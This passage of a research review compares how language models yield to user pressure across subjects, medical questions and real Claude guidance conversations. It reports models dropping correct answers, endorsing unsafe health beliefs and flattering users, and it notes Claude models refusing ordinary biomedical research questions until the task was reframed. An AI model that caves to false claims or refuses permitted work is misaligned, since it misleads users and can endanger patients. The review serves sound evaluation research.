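The expert's credentials also differed by subject. For abstract algebra, the expert was a professor with 15 years of research experience; for law, a practising attorney; and for global facts, only someone who had researched the topic extensively. A weaker credential should make a claim easier to reject, yet all five models followed the expert most often on global facts, so the difference in credentials probably did not cause that result. It could have contributed to the smaller gap between medicine and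 law. Testing every credential with every subject would separate the effect of the credential from that of the subject.

It also matters whether the claim appears in the question or after the model has answered. Post-training lowered the follow rate on PARROT by 12.6 and 27.3 points in two small Qwen3.5 models. In the models that Yao and colleagues studied, it had the opposite effect, making them quicker to drop an answer when a user objected. The two results are compatible because PARROT includes the expert's claim in the question, so the model has no earlier answer to defend. PARROT therefore measures how well a model resists a misleading question, which may differ from how well it holds firm in an argument.

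### Medical research questions

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on yes-or-no questions in three domains and found them least firm in medicine. BoolQ contains general knowledge questions, such as whether identical twins can be of different sexes. LatentHatred tests whether a model recognises implied hate speech. PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of biomedical research. A typical one is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards, and the answer comes from the study that investigated it.

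A simulated user spent four turns arguing for the wrong answer. In some conversations the user only repeated it, and in others the user added logical arguments, claims of credibility or emotional appeals. GPT-4o wrote these additions, which could include invented facts. After each turn, the researchers asked the model the original question again, but left that question and its answer out of the conversation. They defined robustness as 100 minus the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly at first and wrongly by the fourth turn.

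| Model | PubMedQA (medical research) | BoolQ (general knowledge) | LatentHatred (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 28.8% | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 17.2% | 60.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 12.7% | 45.3% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Mean | 18.0% | 43.5% | 37.7% |

Every model was less robust on medical research than on general knowledge, and for GPT-4o-mini the gap was 41 points. The scoring probably does not explain this, because a question that a model gets wrong from the start counts as robust, which raises scores in subjects the model knows less about.

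These results are evidence against the idea that medical vocabulary alone makes a model firm, but they are much weaker evidence about how models handle dangerous medical advice. Asking whether statins reduced atrial fibrillation in a group of surgical patients looks like ordinary scientific discussion rather than a request for advice, and so does a user's claim that another trial found the opposite. Safety tuning that targets harmful requests would probably have little effect on the answer.

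Lower confidence may explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues tried to remove uncertain questions by keeping only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, which excluded 26% of PubMedQA and 14% of BoolQ. But they used GPT-4o's selection for all six models, and a model with three billion parameters could still be uncertain about questions that GPT-4o answers confidently.

GPT-4o-mini was often able to keep its medical answers when told to. The researchers instructed it to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments, and tested it on a smaller set of questions, chosen because it had earlier caved on them in some condition. Robustness rose from 40.4% to 81.6% on PubMedQA and from 65.0% to 88.6% on BoolQ, so the gap between the two shrank from 25 points to 7. Ignorance therefore can't be the main reason GPT-4o-mini gave way in medicine. The instruction may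 also have made the model reject valid objections, but the experiment couldn't show this because no user raised one.

Hate speech is closer to what safety tuning covers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such training made GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-7B firm on it. But Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B, which presumably had safety tuning too, were much less firm on hate speech than on general knowledge. Safety tuning might make a model resist users who insist that a hateful post is harmless but yield more easily to users who insist that a harmless post is hateful. The averages do not separate these cases.

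### Mathematics and medical advice

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) compared 500 algebra problems with 500 medical questions closer to those that patients ask, about symptoms, prevention and who is at risk. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and challenged each answer with eight rebuttals, four as replies in the same conversation and four in a new prompt that disputed the answer in advance. Both sets began with a bare statement that the answer was wrong, then added claimed expertise, a justification and finally an invented citation with an abstract. The rebuttals supported a wrong answer if the model had been right, and the right answer if it had been wrong.

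The models switched between right and wrong in 59% of the mathematical responses and 57% of the medical ones. But the two subjects differed greatly in how many of those switches were from right to wrong and how many were from wrong to right.

| Change after the rebuttal | Mathematics | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 531 (5.8%) | 1,719 (27.5%) |
| Wrong to right | 4,853 (53.3%) | 1,826 (29.3%) |
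| Responses analysed | about 9,100 | about 6,240 |

Harmful changes made up almost five times as large a share of responses in medicine as in mathematics. But these percentages are out of all responses, including those where the model started out wrong, so they are not flip rates. In mathematics, 53% of cases ended in a correction, so the models must have started out wrong in at least that many. They therefore lost at least 12.5% of their right answers in mathematics and at least 39% in medicine. Both rates could be higher, so the counts alone do not prove that the models were firmer in mathematics.

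Fanous and colleagues excluded responses that refused the question, went off topic or contained unrelated invented content, which removed about 24% of the mathematical responses and 48% of the medical ones. If many of the excluded medical responses were refusals, the analysis left out some of the behaviour that safety tuning is most likely to produce.

Even so, the remaining medical answers were vulnerable to pressure. Claude changed 758 medical responses from right to wrong and only 577 from wrong to right. Rebuttals with an invented citation did the most damage, especially in medicine. This may be because published studies are normally a good reason to change a medical answer, and the models couldn't look up the citations.

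### School subjects and a struggling student

Domain gaps also appear among subjects that safety tuning rarely targets. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutor a simulated student who held a common misconception in one of six subjects. After the tutor's first reply, the student pushed back by citing an advanced context in which the misconception might seem true, saying that the claim was in their notes, or begging the tutor not to say that they were wrong.

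The tutors endorsed the misconception or gave an unclear correction in 17.5% of conversations about chemistry, 16.9% about economics, 13.6% about mathematics, 13.2% about physics, 12.8% about computer science and 10.4% about biology. Rates can therefore differ by seven points between subjects without any obvious difference in safety tuning.

The subjects in which a model held firm also depended on the kind of pressure. In computer science, GPT-5.2 failed in only 1.6% of conversations when the student cited an advanced context, but in 19.8% when the student appealed to its sympathy. Claude's highest failure rate was 30.2%, in chemistry when the student cited an advanced context. Chemists often describe the same process at several levels, so such an argument may sound more plausible there. Someone who tested only that kind of pressure could easily mistake this result for a general weakness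 in chemistry.

The ranking also depends on how strictly one judges a gentle correction. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged every reply, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disagreements between the judges and counted 520 as failures. The judges disagreed most often about economics, in 15.2% of cases, and least about biology and computer science, in 8.6% each. The subjects with more failures may partly be those where the tutors hedged more.

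### Twenty-five turns of argument

The newest models in these comparisons still give up many correct answers if the user argues for long enough. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on 100 everyday questions that contain a false premise, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of the premise. It read each reply and chose from 24 tactics to write the next challenge, for up to 25 turns. In a second set of 100 questions, the premise was a stereotype about a group of people.

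Tang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed only when it stated the false premise as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the share of questions on which each commercial model had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
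| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model on which the first reply already lacked the correct fact. With those questions excluded, the models gave up 64% to 97% of their initially correct positions within 25 turns.

These rates are far above the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found after three rounds of pressure on easily checked facts. Conversation length explains only part of the difference, because even the firmest model collapsed on a quarter of the questions within five turns. The adaptive user also matters. When Tang and colleagues used fixed scripts instead, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at five turns fell from 50% to 20% on the same questions. Everyday explanations may also be easier to dispute than a capital city or a date.

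When the models gave in on false facts, their reasoning often still contained the correct fact. This happened in 83% of the cases where the researchers could see the reasoning for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for logical arguments, which were deliberately fallacious. We would not expect either result if the models had simply become convinced that the user was right.

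All four models were firmer on stereotypes than on facts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to developers training models not to endorse stereotypes, but not giving them equivalent training to defend a correct fact against a persistent user. This is the simplest form of the safety explanation, and the size of the gap makes it plausible. However, the researchers did not vary the training, and the models had a firmer grasp of the stereotype questions to begin with, since all four initially took the correct position on them.

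The definition of collapse probably also widens the gap. A model could avoid stating a stereotype as a general truth but still advise the user to act on it. In one conversation, the model told a traveller to behave as if everyone in a country were out to get them, which did not count as a collapse. The stereotype results may therefore partly reflect a tendency to avoid certain statements.

### The firmest subject in each experiment

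Only one model, a very small one, was firmer on medicine than on any other subject. None of the three experiments that included medicine focused on dangerous requests, so they don't show whether models are firmer when a user wants to do something harmful.

| Experiment | Pressure | Firmest | Least firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çelebi and colleagues, 13 exam subjects | One false claim from an expert, within the question | Elementary mathematics in four of five models, professional medicine in Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Global facts |
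| Huang and colleagues, three sets of yes-or-no questions | Four turns of repetition, argument or emotional appeal | General knowledge on average, hate speech in four of six models | Medical research on average |
| Fanous and colleagues, mathematics and medical advice | Rebuttals ranging from bare disagreement to an invented citation | Mathematics by share of all responses, uncertain by flip rate | Medical advice, with the same uncertainty |
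| Kasneci and Kasneci, six school subjects | One appeal to an advanced context, the student's notes or sympathy | Biology | Chemistry |
| Tang and colleagues, false facts and stereotypes | Up to 25 turns from a user who adapts to each reply | Stereotypes | Everyday facts |

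## Experiments inside medicine: which medical answers hold and which give way

False medical claims differ greatly in how much harm they can do. A user who insists on the wrong number of people with a rare disease will probably hurt nobody, but one who insists that a drooping face can wait until morning may be having a stroke. A model that reacts to danger should hold firmer against the second user, while one that reacts to medical wording should treat both alike.

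Several experiments from 2026 compare medical questions with one another, so they can help tell these two possibilities apart. They cannot show whether models hold firmer in medicine than in other domains, because they don't test matched non-medical questions under the same pressure. A model that gives up 20% of its correct diagnoses might give up 5% or 50% of its correct answers about history.

### 500 questions, challenged in 48 ways

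Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, took 500 questions from MedQuAD, the collection of consumer health questions that Fanous and colleagues had also used. Another model wrote one plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked that it was false. A simulated user then put the claim to five models in 48 ways, which combined four features of the conversation:

- The user was a layperson, a nurse, a medical student or a physician.
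- The user offered no evidence, one invented journal article, or invented guidelines backed by unnamed experts.
- The claim arrived with the question (single-turn) or after the model had answered (multi-turn).
- The model's instructions either contained the verified answer or did not.

The researchers ran each model ten times on every combination for every question, which made 1.2 million trials. This factorial design paired every role with every kind of evidence, and combined the other factors the same way, so they could compare physicians with laypeople while everything else stayed the same.

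All five models have open weights and date from 2024 or 2025, so they are old by now. In the multi-turn trials, Ping and colleagues kept only conversations in which the first answer was right, so these trials measure caving directly. The models caved in 6.99% of these conversations, ranging from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the replies, including its own, but its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 480.

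To separate the influences on caving, the researchers fitted a mixed model. This is a regression with a term for each feature they varied, plus an adjustment for each individual question and each language model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + role + evidence + verified answer + question + language model

Here *p* is the probability of caving, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. The adjustments keep a few very easy or very hard questions from distorting the estimated effect of a factor such as the user's role. The spread of the adjustments also measures how much questions and models differ.

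In multi-turn trials, vulnerability to caving varied more between questions than between models. The odds of caving were about 16 times as high on a highly vulnerable question (one standard deviation above average) as on an average one, and about 5.6 times as high for a highly vulnerable model as for an average one. If an average model caved on an average question 1% of the time, it would cave on a highly vulnerable question about 14% of the time, and a highly vulnerable model would cave on the average question about 5% of the time.

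This is evidence against medicine being one protected domain, since uniform protection would leave less variation between medical questions. But five models are too few to measure well how much models differ. Each question was also tested with only one false claim, so some "vulnerable questions" may only appear vulnerable because that claim was unusually believable.

### Treatment questions and prevalence questions

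The first author and a physician sorted the 500 questions into five categories. The rates below pool single-turn and multi-turn trials, so they don't measure caving alone.

| Category | Questions | Accepted the false claim | With the verified answer in the instructions | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology and risk factors | 45 | 16.6% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Symptoms and diagnosis | 93 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
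| Causes and genetics | 108 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Treatment and management | 102 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Disease overview and outlook | 152 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.5% |

These results only partly fit the idea that models hold firm where errors are dangerous. Models accepted few false claims about treatment, where an error can injure someone, and many more about how many people have a disease, where an error is mostly harmless. But they were firmest on general descriptions of diseases and their outlook, where an error is usually less dangerous than one about treatment.

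Ignorance does not fully explain the epidemiology result either, because models accepted 13.7% of those claims even when shown the right answer. A more likely reason is that figures for how common a disease is vary between countries and change over time, so a user with a different figure may seem to have better data. But the result comes from only 45 questions, and the researchers did not measure how plausible each claim was.

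### Doctors, students and invented evidence

In multi-turn trials, the models' odds of caving depended heavily on the user's claimed job. The odds were 2.62 times as high with a physician as with a layperson, 2.19 times as high with a medical student, and 1.23 times as high with a nurse practitioner. Some deference to physicians is reasonable, since they are more often right about medicine. But the models deferred more to a student than to a nurse practitioner, who has far more training. The wording of the users' claims may explain this, because the student cited medical coursework and the nurse practitioner cited only clinical experience.

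Commercial models show the same weakness. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to medical exam questions that models answered correctly without it. After a correction for random changes, GPT-5.2 adopted the suggestion about 3% of the time when the user gave no credentials and 17% of the time when the user claimed to be a medical expert. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate rose from 4% to 27%. The effect was much smaller when the developer's instructions, rather than the user, mentioned the expert.

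Invented evidence made the models that Ping and colleagues tested more likely to accept the false claim in single-turn trials, but less likely to cave in multi-turn trials. In the multi-turn trials, the rate of caving fell from 8.69% with no evidence to 5.67% with invented guidelines and experts. Fanous and colleagues, by contrast, had found that invented citations made models cave the most.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the newer experiment changed the wording along with the evidence. The user without evidence ended by asking "Are you sure about your previous answer?", while the user with guidelines began by strongly disagreeing. The question invites the model to reconsider its earlier answer, and the reasoning of two of the models suggests that this matters. When the verified answer was available, these models caved about 77% of the time if more than 40%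 of the sentences in their reasoning went over their earlier answer, and less than 2% of the time if few did. This is only a correlation, and a model may go over its earlier answer because it is already about to cave.

### Four objections to a diagnosis

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, measured how long models keep a diagnosis as a user becomes more insistent. They gave ten models 897 clinical case reports, and a simulated user objected to each diagnosis up to four times. The user first expressed confusion, then repeated a misconception, then described a personal counterexample, and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted. The model o4-mini wrote the objections and judged whether the diagnosis had changed.

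The metric, Resistance, is the share of cases in which a model has kept its first answer through every objection so far. It shows how often models give in at each objection, which an average flip time can hide. The models come from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions have replaced all of them.

| Model | Resistance after one objection | Resistance after four |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% |
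| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 91.9% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 85.3% |
| o4-mini | 93.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% |

Both Claude models initially refused to answer questions about biomedical research, apparently because they treated them as requests for medical advice. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions to present the task as an academic one. Yet these same models dropped more than half of their diagnoses after a user merely expressed confusion. A model that is cautious about discussing medicine may therefore still abandon a medical answer once it has given one.

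Any change of answer lowers the resistance score, even a change from wrong to right, so a low score does not necessarily mean caving. Kim and colleagues separated changes to right answers from changes to wrong ones only for the research questions, where the answer was yes, no or maybe. GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. This gap may not reflect poor judgement, because the objections did not necessarily supply the right answer when the model was wrong. The OpenAI models also tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, which probably explains some of the wrong answers they kept.

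### Patients who are sure of the wrong disease

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models and two recent commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which powered the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time. The researchers switched off extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

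A simulated patient described one of 1,391 cases, and the model listed its five most likely diagnoses. The patient then insisted on one belief for three turns without adding any symptoms or test results. The belief could be the correct diagnosis, a closely related disease, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that does not exist. A model that weighs evidence should more easily reject the beliefs later in this list.

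On average, models adopted the patient's wrong disease in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that disease was closely related to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the related disease in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the disease was invented, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from 2025, adopted it in half.

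Counting only how often a model adopts the suggested wrong diagnosis misses some errors, because a model can also switch from the right diagnosis to a disease that nobody mentioned. The next table shows how many initially correct diagnoses some of the models had abandoned after three turns, on the 527 cases drawn from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Related disease | Unrelated disease | Unrelated organ | Invented disease |
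|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.6% | 16.3% | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.9% | 18.9% | 23.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.0% | 25.4% | 27.8% | 20.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.7% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 64.7% | 72.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |

Pressure does not cause all of these losses. In a control condition, the patient accepted the diagnosis and asked only practical questions, such as what to do next. Across all the cases, GPT-5.6 Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 20.2% of these conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 7.9%. The other experiments in this section have no such control, so some of the changes attributed to pressure may also have happened without it.

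In a second control, the patient voiced doubt but named no disease. This changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, and in about 48% for Claude Sonnet 5. Vague doubt therefore changed the diagnosis more often than most of the specific theories patients proposed, possibly because it gave the model no named disease to check against the symptoms and reject.

Models gave up diagnoses less often when they were more certain of them, but they still gave up many. Even when Claude Sonnet 5 gave its diagnosis the highest confidence rating, it dropped that diagnosis in 42.0% of the conversations with a vaguely doubtful patient, compared with 6.6% when the patient asked only practical questions. Models give almost all their answers high confidence ratings, so the researchers also measured certainty from the probabilities that six open models assigned to their diagnoses. Under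 vague doubt, these models gave up 46.0% of the diagnoses they were most certain of and 75.3% of those they were least certain of. Lower confidence can therefore explain some of the variation within medicine.

Manoranjan and colleagues also tested conversations in which the patient stated the right diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of them. Its first diagnosis was wrong in about 40% of cases, so it accepted roughly one correction in six. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about three in four. The scoring required a close match between disease names, so some of Claude's "wrong" diagnoses were probably right but worded differently. Still, Claude was both the firmest model and among the hardest to correct, as GPT-4o was on the safety questions in DuET-PD.

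More capable models may give in to pressure less often. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations under five levels of pressure and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave in only occasionally, but that comparison used just ten patient records.

### When giving in could hurt the patient

The researchers did not vary how dangerous a wrong diagnosis would be. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, chose only beliefs that could lead to harm. Their 600 scripted conversations are split equally among users who want a medicine or treatment they should not have, users who want to manage a health problem unsafely at home, and users who have warning signs of serious illness but do not want to seek care. Each user states the belief, then argues for it over four more turns by citing personal experience,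 friends and family, and online material, and finally by demanding agreement.

Across 20 models, 5.9% of first replies endorsed the unsafe belief. That share rose to 58.5% after the user cited personal experience and to 75.7% by the final turn. GPT-5.4-Mini was the safest, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its replies over the five turns, compared with 66.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Those two models were released in 2026, and the other 18 are older open models.

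A reply that supported the belief counted as unsafe even if it included warnings. This strict rule makes sense in medicine, since a user may ignore the warning and act on the belief. It also makes these rates higher than they would be if only replies that stated the false belief outright counted as unsafe.

Models agreed most often with users who wanted to put off care, at 55.5% of replies, compared with 50.4% for unsafe care at home and 45.6% for medication. Every case about putting off care called for medical attention, but only 130 of the 200 medication cases did, so danger alone cannot explain which answers held. Models may agree more often about putting off care because safety training examples mostly show users asking for something harmful, such as a drug. A user who wants to hear that chest pain can wait is asking only for reassurance, so the conversation may not resemble those examples.

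Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, found a pattern that fits this reading. They simulated emergency patients who pressed 19 models for care that medical guidelines advise against. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan, 37.9% of requests for antibiotics for a sinus infection, and 27.2% of requests for opioids for back pain. Of the three, opioids are the most obvious target for safety tuning. But the study used only one scenario for each type of request, and a scan can seem like the careful choice, which may make models more likely to agree to it.

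Users can pressure a model into dropping a correct medical answer by appealing to caution. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of pressure on nine models from 2025 or earlier, using medical questions that leading models could answer. GPT-4o lost 58.1% of its right answers when the user presented a wrong alternative as the safer choice, slightly less than the 63.1% it lost to a plausible but faulty argument. It lost 96.2% to a supposed chief of medicine, but only 16.2% when the user just kept asking it to check.

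### Dangerous requests and false claims

Models do much better when someone simply asks for dangerous help. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 requests that a model should refuse or redirect, such as requests for help with poisoning someone. The user makes no false claim and does not argue. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the requests, GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8% and Grok-4.3 to 8.7%.

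Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the MedHarm requests, but it gave up 79.2% of its correct diagnoses when a patient insisted on a related disease. Taken alone, these results might suggest that models avoid dangerous answers but not wrong ones.

However, the two tests differ in pressure as well as danger. When users argued, Llama-3.1-8B gave way on dangerous subjects too. It endorsed an unsafe belief at least once in 86.2% of its MedPRESS conversations, and it abandoned nearly all of its correct answers to safety questions in DuET-PD. Its MedHarm refusals might have held under similar pressure, since the MedPRESS beliefs are less blatant than a request to poison someone. But its low MedHarm score isn't evidence of that, because nobody pressed the model after it refused.

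Medical training offers another hint that refusing dangerous requests and keeping correct answers are separate behaviors. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with further medical training, gave up about half as many correct diagnoses as Gemma-3-27B when the patient insisted on a related disease. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, another medically trained model, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the MedHarm requests, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, so medical training appears to have weakened its refusals. It does not always do so, since another medical version of Llama was unsafe on only 4.8% of the requests. The MedGemma and UltraMedical results are also hard to compare because the models and their training differ.

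These studies therefore support only the conclusion that the leading general-purpose models rarely help with plainly dangerous medical requests when a user asks once. They do not show that models resist dangerous falsehoods more firmly than harmless ones when a user insists. Showing that would require applying the same pressure to dangerous and harmless medical claims that the model was equally sure were false, and none of these experiments did so.

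## Deployed assistants: what real conversations and developers' records show

Almost all the users in the experiments so far were simulated, and researchers decided what they would argue about. Developers can also study how their assistants respond when real people ask for help. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers sampled one million conversations from claude.ai in March and April 2026. Removing repeat users left about 639,000. A classifier found roughly 38,000 of these in which someone asked what they should do in their own life, such as whether to take a job. Requests for general information did not count.

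An automatic grader then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The table gives the rates for two domains and for all guidance, and the upper limits that the published figures imply for two other domains.

| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Conversations with sycophancy |
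|---|---|---|
| Spirituality | under 5% | 38% |
| Relationships | 12% | 25% |
| Health and wellness | 27% | below about 11% (implied) |
| Professional and career | 26% | below about 12% (implied) |
| All guidance | 100% | 9% |

The limits follow from Anthropic's remark that relationships had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, and a quarter of those were sycophantic, which is 3% of all guidance conversations. Health made up 27% of the total and had fewer sycophantic conversations than relationships, so its sycophancy rate must have been below 3/27, or about 11%.

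The safety explanation predicts a low rate of sycophancy for health. According to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), Anthropic rated 81% of the health conversations as high-stakes, which gives developers an obvious reason to train for them. But Claude was also much less sycophantic about careers than about relationships, and careers are not an obvious target for safety tuning. Any explanation has to account for relationships and spirituality, the unusual domains here, as well as for health.

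Spirituality may be a special case. ThePrint reports that when users asked for tarot or astrological readings, Claude sometimes acted as a fortune teller and predicted what they hoped to hear. Some of those users probably wanted a performance, and it's unclear whether giving them one should count as sycophancy.

Claude was also more cautious when more was at stake. According to ThePrint, it acknowledged its limits in 47% of guidance conversations overall and in 72% of the very high-stakes ones. That suggests its caution depends on the kind of conversation, but giving a disclaimer is different from holding firm. The Claude models in Kim and colleagues' experiment were cautious about medicine but still abandoned their diagnoses easily.

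### Advice is different from a factual dispute

These rates do not measure caving, because most requests for guidance have no correct answer for the model to abandon. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth when the person objected. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, said the messages were not clingy but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The second reply seems better, but there is no correct answer to check it against.

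The same assistant can hold firm on facts but give way more easily on personal matters. For TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent told ChatGPT, running GPT-6, that the capital of Australia was Sydney and that 51 was a prime number. ChatGPT stuck to the correct answer through three challenges on each. He then described a quarrel in which Alex cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner an hour beforehand and, speaking as Alex, asked who was more in the wrong. ChatGPT blamed Alex, but after two objections that gave no new information about the dinner, it blamed Alex "only slightly".

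These were single chats, so they can't show how often this happens. Still, safety tuning probably doesn't explain why the model held firm about Canberra or prime numbers. A simpler explanation is that the model knew those answers, whereas a verdict on a quarrel depends on judgement and on facts only the user can supply.

### How little pushback explains

Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback is a broader category than user pressure as this report defines it, because some of these users may have had good reasons to object.

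Suppose that the 18% and 9% rates applied in every domain. The expected rates of sycophancy would then be:

- relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%
- elsewhere: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%

The extra pushback would therefore add about half a percentage point. The real difference between relationships and the other domains combined was about 18 points. Even if every person asking about a relationship had pushed back, the expected rate would have been only 18%, well below the actual 25%. (The published figures do not fit together exactly, since the calculation gives an overall rate of about 10% instead of 9%, but the mismatch is far too small to change this result.)

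A large part of the gap probably exists even without pushback, although pushback might increase sycophancy more in relationship conversations than in others. If Claude was sycophantic in only 9% of relationship conversations without pushback, matching the pooled rate, it would have had to be sycophantic in about 85% of those with pushback to reach 25% overall. If it was sycophantic in 50% of those with pushback, the rate without pushback must have been about 18%, twice the pooled rate.

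One likely source is the user's opening account. Claude has only the user's side, and Anthropic found that it often agreed outright that the other person was wrong. When asked, it also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users who get the answer they want in the first reply have no need to push back.

Length could matter even more. ThePrint reports that relationship conversations averaged 22 turns, compared with fewer than 7 for parenting, where users pushed back only 7.9% of the time. (One overall pushback figure in the article does not match Anthropic's, so its details are best treated as approximate.) A longer conversation gives Claude more chances to say something sycophantic. For illustration, suppose that each turn had an independent 1.3% chance of containing sycophancy:

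- after 7 turns: 1 − 0.987⁷ ≈ 9%
- after 22 turns: 1 − 0.987²² ≈ 25%

A constant risk per turn could therefore produce a gap about as large as the observed one. The calculation is crude because conversations vary in length and turns are not independent, but it shows why a rate per conversation can't establish that Claude is more sycophantic about relationships in any given turn. Rates per turn, or a comparison of conversations of equal length, would help settle this.

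Users also choose when to push back, which complicates the comparison between 18% and 9%. Early results from an Oxford group, reported in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), show that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Conversations with pushback may therefore have begun with franker replies than the others, in which case the comparison understates the effect of arguing. But the grader partly judged whether Claude kept its position when challenged. Claude could fail that test only if someone challenged it, which would make the effect look larger.

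Users also choose their own topics, which creates a similar difficulty. Someone who asks Claude about a medicine probably wants the right dose, while someone who asks about a partner may want Claude to take their side. An experimenter can script the same message for both users, but Anthropic could only observe what each of them chose to write.

### A model as the judge

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations in the guidance study. Anthropic checked a small subset of the verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, and says some conversations may still be in the wrong category. In later work with outside researchers, Anthropic found that results from this kind of automated grading are sensitive to the wording of the question given to the grader, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations.

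Sycophancy is particularly easy to misjudge. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when Claude writes free-form descriptions of groups of conversations, it may call ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". The guidance study used a classifier, so the warning does not apply to it directly. The appendix recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is, but a classifier that relies on the same model could share some of the bias.

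When a behaviour is rare, high agreement with human graders is weaker evidence that an AI grader is accurate. In an earlier study that drew on about 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic refined its method until Claude and human graders agreed more than 80% of the time. If 9% of conversations are sycophantic, a grader that never reported sycophancy would agree with a perfect human grader 91% of the time.

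Random errors cannot easily explain the gap between domains, though. If the grader wrongly flagged 4% of the frank conversations in every domain, these false alarms would make up about two-fifths of the 9% overall rate but only about an eighth of the 25% rate for relationships. To create the gap, the grader would have to wrongly flag frank conversations more often when they were about relationships. This is possible, because sympathy for someone in a painful situation can look like agreement with their side.

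### Training on relationships, improving elsewhere

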